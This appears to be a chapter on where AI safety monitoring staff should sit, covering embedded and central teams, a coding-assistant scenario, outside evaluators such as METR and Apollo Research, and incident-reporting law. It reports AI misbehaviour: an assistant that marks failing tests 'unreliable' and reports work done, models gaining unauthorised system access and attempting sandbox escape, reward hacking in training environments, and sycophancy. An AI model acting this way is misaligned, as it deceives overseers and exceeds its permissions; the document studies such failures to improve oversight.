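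Central standards may also fail to cover a system that nobody thought to include. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not cover these platforms.

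When Anthropic searched the conversations afterwards, a model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from attack tests, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely. An engineer who worked with the platform's team might have noticed the setting, but only if she knew the filters were supposed to run there.

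It can also be unclear which team is responsible for a problem. The technical lead at Google asked whether sycophancy in a model is a safety fault or a quality fault. If a central team handles safety and a product team handles quality, each may leave sycophancy to the other. A risk that staff have discussed may then go untested, as sycophancy did before OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

Finally, central staff can also have bad incentives. Suppose the company judges its head of safety only on the number of incidents, and she counts just a quarter of the \$400 cost of having staff approve pauses. Her threshold falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, so she will impose the limit even when 19 out of 20 alarms are false, and product managers will soon learn to resist her.

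### Combining the two

The mixed form is meant to keep the embedded engineer's knowledge while protecting her pay from the people whose launch she may delay. The central team sets common definitions of severity, receives a copy of every alert and provides colleagues who can check her reasoning. It can also move her to another product every year or two, before she gets too used to one team's habits.

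A safety employee embedded in a product team has two groups to satisfy. The product team may treat her as an inspector and stop inviting her to meetings, which would remove the reason for embedding her. Or she may spend all her time fixing the team's urgent bugs while the head of safety assumes she is reviewing alerts. The head of safety and the product team's manager therefore need to agree on how she divides her time.

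Google's account of Gemini suggests that closer work between safety researchers and the staff who fix current models has benefits and drawbacks. Google's trust and safety teams define what the models should not produce, and the Gemini safety team works with product teams across the company to apply those policies. Google used to have one team for faults in the current model and another for research on the safety of the next. The technical lead said that the two now work together because new models arrive so quickly. The researchers' ideas reach products sooner, but he worried that nobody has enough time for long-term research. Google gives no figures on whether problems are now detected sooner.

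### The three lines of risk management

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The *first line* is the people who build and run a product and manage its risks. The *second line* is specialists who advise the first line, monitor its work and challenge its decisions. The *third line* is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports directly to the board of directors, because the directors would otherwise depend on managers for information about the managers' own performance.

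In an AI developer, the first line of defense would be the research leads and product managers, up to the executive responsible for them. The second would include a risk team and the legal and compliance staff, under a chief risk officer. Large technology companies already have internal auditors, who would need to learn about AI, while a smaller laboratory might have to appoint its first. Auditors could examine a model, and could also check whether the company's monitors run where managers believe they do.

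For the streaming company, the billing engineer and the assistant's product manager would be in the first line, and the head of safety would be in the second. An embedded safety engineer who reports to the head of safety would work beside the first line but belong to the second, so someone else should also judge whether the monitors she writes are good enough. An internal auditor could list every route to the assistant, send a planted failure through each, and tell the board which ones produced no alert. A similar check on Anthropic's contractor platforms could have revealed that the filters were off.

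The model has well-known weaknesses. Additional lines cost money, and when three groups share responsibility for a risk, each may assume that another is handling it. The second line may also see only what the first chooses to show it. Many companies adopted the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, but no good study has shown that it reduces harm. Its popularity is weak evidence that it works, since companies also adopt such models because regulators recommend them. For AI developers, the main argument for it is that someone should check for gaps between teams.

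For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave its internal Stress-Testing Team the passages it had removed from the public version and asked the team whether removing them was appropriate. It gave METR, an outside evaluator, the same access. Sharing the removed passages protects against a misleading public report. Full internal audit also requires reviewers who report to the board, so that the managers they criticise can't affect their careers.

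### Reliability engineering as a comparison

*Site reliability engineers*, who keep large online services running and respond to failures, use an *error budget* to settle arguments about when to stop releasing features. They and the product team agree in advance how many failures are acceptable over a period. If the service exceeds that number, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service recovers. The two sides don't have to argue about stopping at that point, because they accepted the rule before they knew whom it would inconvenience.

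Suppose the streaming company wants 99.9 per cent of its 200,000 daily conversations to succeed. Its error budget is then 200 failures a day, or 6,000 in 30 days. The 417 wrong pauses would use only 7 per cent of that, so the rule wouldn't stop anything, and they would count only once someone recognised them as failures. An error budget works for failures the company already measures, and separate budgets for serious failures would make it more useful. Someone still needs the authority to act when they suspect a new kind of failure.

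AI developers have set rules in advance for much larger risks. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic may pause whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. That freedom covers dangers nobody has listed, but it has an effect only if someone in the company decides to use it.

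Reliability engineers' skills transfer well to AI products. The Gemini product manager praised their ability to imagine how things might go wrong, and suggested that they write a few tests for the worst outcomes and run them at every release. But they are used to failures that show up in error codes and response times, so they will need training to recognize plausible but false answers.

### Safety teams that OpenAI dissolved or moved

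OpenAI has repeatedly changed where its safety staff work. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which was trying to work out how to safely build AI that is smarter than humans, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Later that year it created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later dissolved that team and reassigned its seven employees.

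A larger change followed in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also described one executive in charge of both groups.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputed the report, according to an update the next day in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the team still existed (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The leaders for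 cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

The two accounts may describe much the same people in different terms. If specialists work in separate groups but share a manager who can compare their findings, the arrangement resembles the mixed form. If they share only a name, the company has lost its central team. The spokesperson named the leaders' manager but did not say who can stop a release, which matters more for monitoring than whether the team officially exists.

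Putting research and safety under one executive could speed up repairs, because that person can move researchers between the two. But the same executive would also have to decide whether a safety concern justifies delaying research they are responsible for. It therefore matters a lot whether the head of safety can appeal to someone higher.

Little is known about the effects of OpenAI's reorganisations. According to ETV Bharat, some employees saw the repeated changes as a sign of instability. OpenAI has not published detection delays from before and after any of them. The first warning before the July attack on Hugging Face came in May, so the changes made in July cannot explain why it failed to reach the right people. The Superalignment and mission alignment teams were not mainly there to monitor products, so closing them is a poor test of how well embedded monitoring works.

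### Anthropic's temporary move of product engineers

Anthropic moved staff in the other direction, from products to shared safety work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes an effort that began in early April. The company temporarily assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

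Engineers who know the products can find weaknesses that a central security team would miss, and they may take better habits back to their old teams. The criteria for returning also kept managers from quietly taking the engineers back when a deadline approached. Anthropic reports that fewer accounts have permanent access to sensitive systems and that computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default, among other results. It has not published failure counts from before and after the move.

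However, Anthropic acknowledges that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The 150 extra people were assigned to known priorities, and evaluations were not among them. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. The earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

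A second change in April is closer to the mixed form. Anthropic trains models partly in environments, artificial tasks that reward success. Some of these tasks reward cheating or can be solved only by cheating, and staff were creating environments faster than reviewers could check them. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month. The people who had built each environment tested and repaired it, and it had to pass a rebuilt review process before it could be used in training again. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use.

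This division of work makes sense because the builder knows the task best but also has a reason to want it approved. But a separate reviewer doesn't guarantee a good decision. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss and expects reviewers to work more closely with the builders, which should give the reviewers some of the context they lacked.

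The company believes its work on environments is a major reason its released models behave better than they otherwise would. As a test, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its closed environment and attack other systems, while released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed environments can do harm, but it doesn't show which staffing arrangement is best at finding them.

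### A coding assistant on a Thursday night

Suppose a software company sells a coding assistant that its own 400 engineers also use. The assistant can write code, run tests and release new versions of programs. The company has two other AI products and has embedded two safety engineers in each of the three product teams. All six report to the head of safety.

An engineer who works 40 hours a week is away for 76 per cent of the week, so most alerts could arrive when she is not there. The six engineers therefore share on-call duty across all three products, each taking one week in six. They write short guides to their own products for colleagues who may have to answer alerts about products they don't know well.

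At ten on Thursday evening, a monitor flags four sessions in which the assistant could not get a program to pass a test. In each session, the assistant labelled the test "unreliable", which makes the release system skip it, and reported that the work was finished. No grader covers this behaviour, and the engineer on duty normally works on the company's search product.

**Access to logs.** She can immediately open the complete trajectories of internal sessions, including tool results and the assistant's instructions. She can open a customer's session only if a monitor has flagged it and the customer's contract allows review. The system records every access. She reads the four trajectories in 20 minutes and estimates a one in four chance that the assistant is hiding real faults.

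**Power to pause.** The company decided in advance what she may do without asking:

| Measure | Who can order it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block one kind of action | Engineer on duty | 24 hours |
| Require human approval for every action | Engineer on duty | 4 hours |
| Switch the assistant off | Head of safety or the executive on duty; the engineer if neither answers within 15 minutes | Until they review it |

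Blocking the assistant from labelling tests overnight would cost about \$500, because engineers would have to label them by hand. If the fault is real, releasing untested code could cost \$5,000. The block is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 10 per cent, so she orders it and leaves everything else running. Only the head of safety can extend the block beyond 24 hours.

On Friday morning, one of the coding assistant's own safety engineers reads the alert. She knows that on Tuesday the product team added an instruction not to let unreliable tests delay a release. She checks 40 tests the assistant has labelled since then and finds that 11 had correctly detected faults. A central analyst searches the other products for similar instructions and finds one in a tool that edits databases.

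**Appeal.** The product manager has a release due at noon and wants the block lifted. He can appeal to an executive who is not responsible for any of the three products. The block stays in place during the appeal unless it is causing harm, for example by preventing engineers from repairing a failed service. The executive has four hours to decide and must write down her reasons. In this case, she keeps the block but lends the manager two engineers to check the tests by hand.

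**Reporting line.** The head of safety sets the six engineers' pay, reports to the chief executive and has direct access to the board. The product managers can comment on how helpful the engineers are, but not on whether they should have stopped a product. The head of safety judges each decision by what the engineer knew at the time. Judging engineers by how many products they stop or alerts they close would encourage them to improve the count. Workshop attendees raised the same problem with Rao and colleagues and called it Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it.

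The engineers also need a way to report problems without going through the head of safety. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff report possible violations anonymously to a designated officer. In March 2026 Anthropic announced more ways to report, including informal questions, as part of a policy that also forbids retaliation. Those channels are for breaches of its safety policy, but the software company should accept reports about any suspected failure, since a new kind of failure may not break any written rule.

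### Which choices have evidence behind them

Some parts of this design have better support than others.

| Choice | Support |
|---|---|
| Someone on duty at all hours | Arithmetic, and the OpenAI warning that lay unopened in an Australian agency's inbox for almost 36 hours |
| Quick access to full trajectories | Anthropic's server faults of 2025, when limits on access slowed the diagnosis |
| Comparing alerts across products | Arithmetic, and the warning at OpenAI that did not reach the leaders handling a related incident |
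| Small pauses without approval | The cost calculation, which depends on rough estimates of harm |
| A manager outside the product team | Practitioners' accounts of pressure to ship, and judgement |
| The exact time limits and the route of appeal | Judgement |

Each entry in the first three rows is based on one or two known failures, so it shows that a problem can happen but not how often. The choice of reporting line most needs better evidence, because it is hard to change later and there are plausible arguments on both sides.

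A company could use planted alerts to test whether embedded engineers interpret alerts better than central analysts. Suppose it sends 100 to the engineers and 100 similar ones to the analysts, without telling either group which alerts are planted. If the engineers recognise 80 and the analysts 65, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 27. That would be fairly good evidence that knowing the product helps people interpret alerts. It would not show whether an engineer would stop her own manager's launch. To learn that, the company would have to record every recommendation to stop, who accepted or overruled it, and whether the failure turned out to be real.

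## Bringing in outside evaluators and regulators

Safety engineers who report to the head of safety are still paid by the company whose product they may have to stop, and so is the head of safety. Outsiders avoid that conflict, but they usually know less about the product and hear about its failures later. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting people from other organisations work inside their companies with some of the access that staff have. How useful these people are depends largely on what the developer lets them read and publish.

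### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can read that information and publish their conclusions about the risk.

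Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The French technology site Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. The company withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers, but it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

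Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove passages that fall into narrow categories the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text.

The arrangement is the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | Access | Publication |
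|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second level |

METR is the only evaluator at the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio wider rights after that review. New partners start with fewer rights because the company wants to see whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

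METR had published its own conditions the day before the announcement. Reuters reported that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, to let assessments be published promptly, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms clearly meet the condition on redactions. Whether they meet the condition on prompt publication will depend on how long the redaction process takes.

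### A company's practices and a product's traffic

METR has no customer data, so it cannot monitor Anthropic's live products. It examines how the company manages risk, which finds different faults than monitoring does. METR proposes to study three questions about a developer's internal use of AI: what can be learned about the models from the developer's incidents and whether training may be hiding worse behaviour, whether the developer's agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

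An evaluator with this kind of access at the streaming company would not have seen a wrong pause, but she could have asked which products the monitors cover, read the history of dismissed alerts, and found that the analyst who reviewed the pauses had no way to look up the billing rules. She might also have found a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because a newcomer has to ask about settings that employees take for granted.

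Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such work has to happen inside the company. Outside testers used to receive the finished model shortly before its release, but an unreleased model can already do harm while staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and nobody can learn that by testing the model alone. The argument is convincing for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents were still in training. However, Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

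METR's staff have also spent weeks trying to defeat the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR's *Updates* lists new vulnerabilities found at both companies.

### What METR could say about Anthropic's research

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it received an office there, and at least one unwelcome finding did not end the relationship. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

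Two further reports appeared on 5 November. METR's researchers had analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also said Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

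Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the list how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

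Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk that worried METR. In the post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also pointed out that this assessment is separate from the embedded evaluators. Its terms also differed. Anthropic could redact anything not already public from the November reports, while the October arrangement limits redactions to narrow categories. The first report under the October arrangement will be a better test of it.

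### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The tasks in the table come mainly from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
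| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's alignment tests after training |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour |

OpenAI says an assessor may receive source code, training data, unfinished models and access to monitoring systems, depending on the task. Goodfire's work is closer to research support than to an audit because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

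Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of one of these agreements. Six Apollo Research staff will work within OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential.

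The limits are considerable. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees the team may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI itself noted that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. (The parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI.)

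NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This matters for finding new kinds of failure because an employee with an unexplained worry may not want the company to know she raised it. Evaluators would most want to hear from sources like the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May 2026.

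OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more people and can ask the company for statements about what they have learned informally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and left out Altman's pledge. On the published terms, he is right about the commitment, because an employee would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague.

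### Six people in a large laboratory

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects a team with an employee's access to face an employee's volume of documents and spend most of its time keeping up. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach, but no one should be reassured when they report nothing about the rest.

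The arithmetic supports him if the evaluators try to read everything. Suppose each of the six reads 50 trajectories a day and does nothing else. In 20 working days they would read 6,000, giving them a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 2,000 trajectories. To have the same chance of seeing one that occurs once in 100,000, they would need 1,000 working days, or about four years.

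Software can help with the reading but introduces its own errors. When two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones.

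A small team can achieve more by checking the company's monitors than by monitoring the product directly. It could plant test cases to measure how many the monitors catch, or take 50 closed alerts at random and judge whether staff were right to close them. Neither task grows much as the product's traffic grows. But the number of separate systems to check does grow, so Krell, who calls a team of six "a pilot", seems sensible in suggesting that the team expand as the models become more capable.

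### Who chooses, who pays and who edits

Both companies decide which organisations may evaluate them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. If an evaluator publishes something damaging, the company might not invite that evaluator or others back.

METR and Redwood Research said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. They changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI. They also said that they stood by the findings and that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. Their openness about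 the pressure counts in their favour, but readers have no earlier draft to check the final report against.

The same investigation shows how much outside evaluators depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but this grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually had.

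Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of an evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Clubic reports that Anthropic thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay. METR relies on donations and takes no money from developers for its assessments, but developers give it free access to models, which it also uses for research. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, object that METR and Anthropic both have close ties to the AI safety movement. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is a reasonable reply, though people with shared assumptions can disagree about a survey and still overlook the same danger. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would help more than searching for one with no connections.

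The dispute over publication was sharper. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October, a week before it announced the terms with METR.

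Anthropic replied that the account did not match all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions. It keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators, as its first level of access shows. OpenAI said that it sought only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

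More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. No rule requires developers to agree. Developers also have a real interest in secrecy, because the details of how a model is trained are trade secrets as well as evidence about its risks. Some redaction is therefore unavoidable, and the right to dispute it publicly is probably the most valuable term in METR's agreement.

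### Resident inspectors in other industries

Anthropic compares its evaluators with bank examiners. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous decisions early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them. They work for a government agency that can demand documents and order changes.

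Even with those powers, examiners can become too close to the bank. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that they deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One person he interviewed had seen the "capture" of new examiners begin within three weeks. Agencies try to limit this by moving lead examiners to another bank after some years, but they lose knowledge about the old bank each time.

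Examiners may also see a problem and fail to act, which better access would not solve. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors did not grasp how serious the bank's weaknesses were, and that when they did identify problems, they did too little to make the bank fix them quickly. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed.

The access rules for nuclear plants are closer to what METR has asked for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating plant. Federal regulations give inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid the operator from warning staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can normally stay at one site for up to seven years.

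A fault at a plant can still go unnoticed if nobody is looking for it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. People had seen signs of the leak for years, but nobody had put them together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own review concluded that the commission, the operator and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience from other plants. OpenAI had the same difficulty with its agents' messages in May 2026.

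In US aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of approved manufacturers carry out many of the checks needed to certify an aircraft. These employees represent the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them, so they are more like an AI developer's own safety staff than like METR. The arrangement gives the FAA access to more expertise, since it couldn't hire enough engineers to check everything itself.

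After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, investigators examined how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated certification work to Boeing employees. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that, in a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived undue pressure. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight of the aircraft. Congress has since given the FAA more control over who holds these posts and made it illegal to interfere with their work. The lesson for AI developers is that someone outside the company has to check whether safety staff are protected in practice from pressure by their managers.

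The bank and nuclear inspectors failed in different ways, but in both cases outsiders had access and someone still needed to combine the warning signs or insist on a repair. METR isn't entitled to do either. It can publish its findings and hope that the company, its customers or a regulator reacts.

### Reporting duties in law

A developer can also refuse an evaluator altogether. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Developers can still refuse under the White House Accord. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but signing it was voluntary, and the one-page text does not explain how reviews should work.

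Binding duties come mainly from the European Union and individual US states. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and adds duties for the most capable ones, which it classes as having "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the largest models. The table shows where these laws stood at the end of November 2026.

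| Rules | Status | Monitoring | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Duties in force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, keep track of serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Gather evidence after release, including through outside evaluators | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
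| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 at the earliest | Follow a monitoring plan throughout the system's life | Usually 15 days, sooner for the gravest cases |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | 72 hours |

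None of these rules requires the streaming company to look for wrong pauses. The company doesn't develop a large model, and a support assistant for subscriptions is unlikely to count as a high-risk system. Consumer law would apply to the charges, but it doesn't require the company to monitor the assistant.

The rules also leave out many failures at the developers they do cover. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Sycophancy in ChatGPT would not have qualified. The agent's entry into the Medicare portal might not have either, since it injured nobody.

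SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, but it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal deployment. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Most of the deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report and more time before it must report them. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare access and another 29 to email the agency. A 15-day deadline would have cut the second period roughly in half but would not have shortened the first. (SB 53 also requires a report to the state, which does not by itself warn the organisation affected.) A regulator could offset the advantage of poor monitoring by asking for the date of the first occurrence as well as the date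 of discovery, and by questioning developers with long detection delays.

After an incident, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no evaluator has seen. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has tested these claims yet. Lawsuits usually take years, and the prospect of one may make staff more careful about what they write down.

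### Sharing incidents between developers

Public disclosure can prompt other companies to search their own records, as OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure apparently did at Anthropic. If OpenAI had shared what its team observed in May, Anthropic might have started looking two months earlier.

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement under which members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Such a private channel can work quickly, but outsiders cannot see what members share. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish annual anonymised summaries of the incidents reported to it. These will probably be too late and too general to help anyone stop a spreading fault.

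METR has tried a third approach, in which one outside organisation examines several companies together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and could approve which non-public information appeared in the report. Such an evaluator can notice when two developers have the same problem without revealing either one's secrets to the other. However, a leak from the evaluator could expose the secrets of every company involved. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either.

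Aviation has used confidential reports for longer. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. NASA has no power to punish them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. AI developers have no equivalent that covers the whole industry, and a company that fears a lawsuit has good reason not to report a near miss voluntarily.

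Companies can sometimes warn each other about a failure without sharing sensitive data. The streaming company could tell the gym chain that uses the same model about silent substitution. It would need to share the three conditions in its grader and the fact that slow systems trigger the fault, but no conversations or customer names. The gym chain could then search its own logs the same afternoon. The model's developer would be well placed to collect such descriptions, since it knows all its business customers.

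### Comparing the places for oversight

The people who monitor an AI product can work in the product team, in a central safety team, or outside the company. The table puts outside evaluators and regulators in separate columns because their powers are so different. Its entries are judgements about typical arrangements, based on the cases above.

| | Product team | Central safety team | Embedded outside evaluator | Regulator |
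|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours after an alert | Hours to days | Weeks to months | Days after a report, years for a lawsuit |
| Context | Knows this week's changes | Knows the standards and the other products | Can learn much by asking, within agreed limits | Depends on documents and reports |
| Independence | Low if the product manager decides pay | Separate from the product but not from the company | Separate employer, but the company controls access | High, apart from politics and capture |
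| Breadth | One product | All the company's products | One company's practices, sometimes several companies' | Every developer the law covers |
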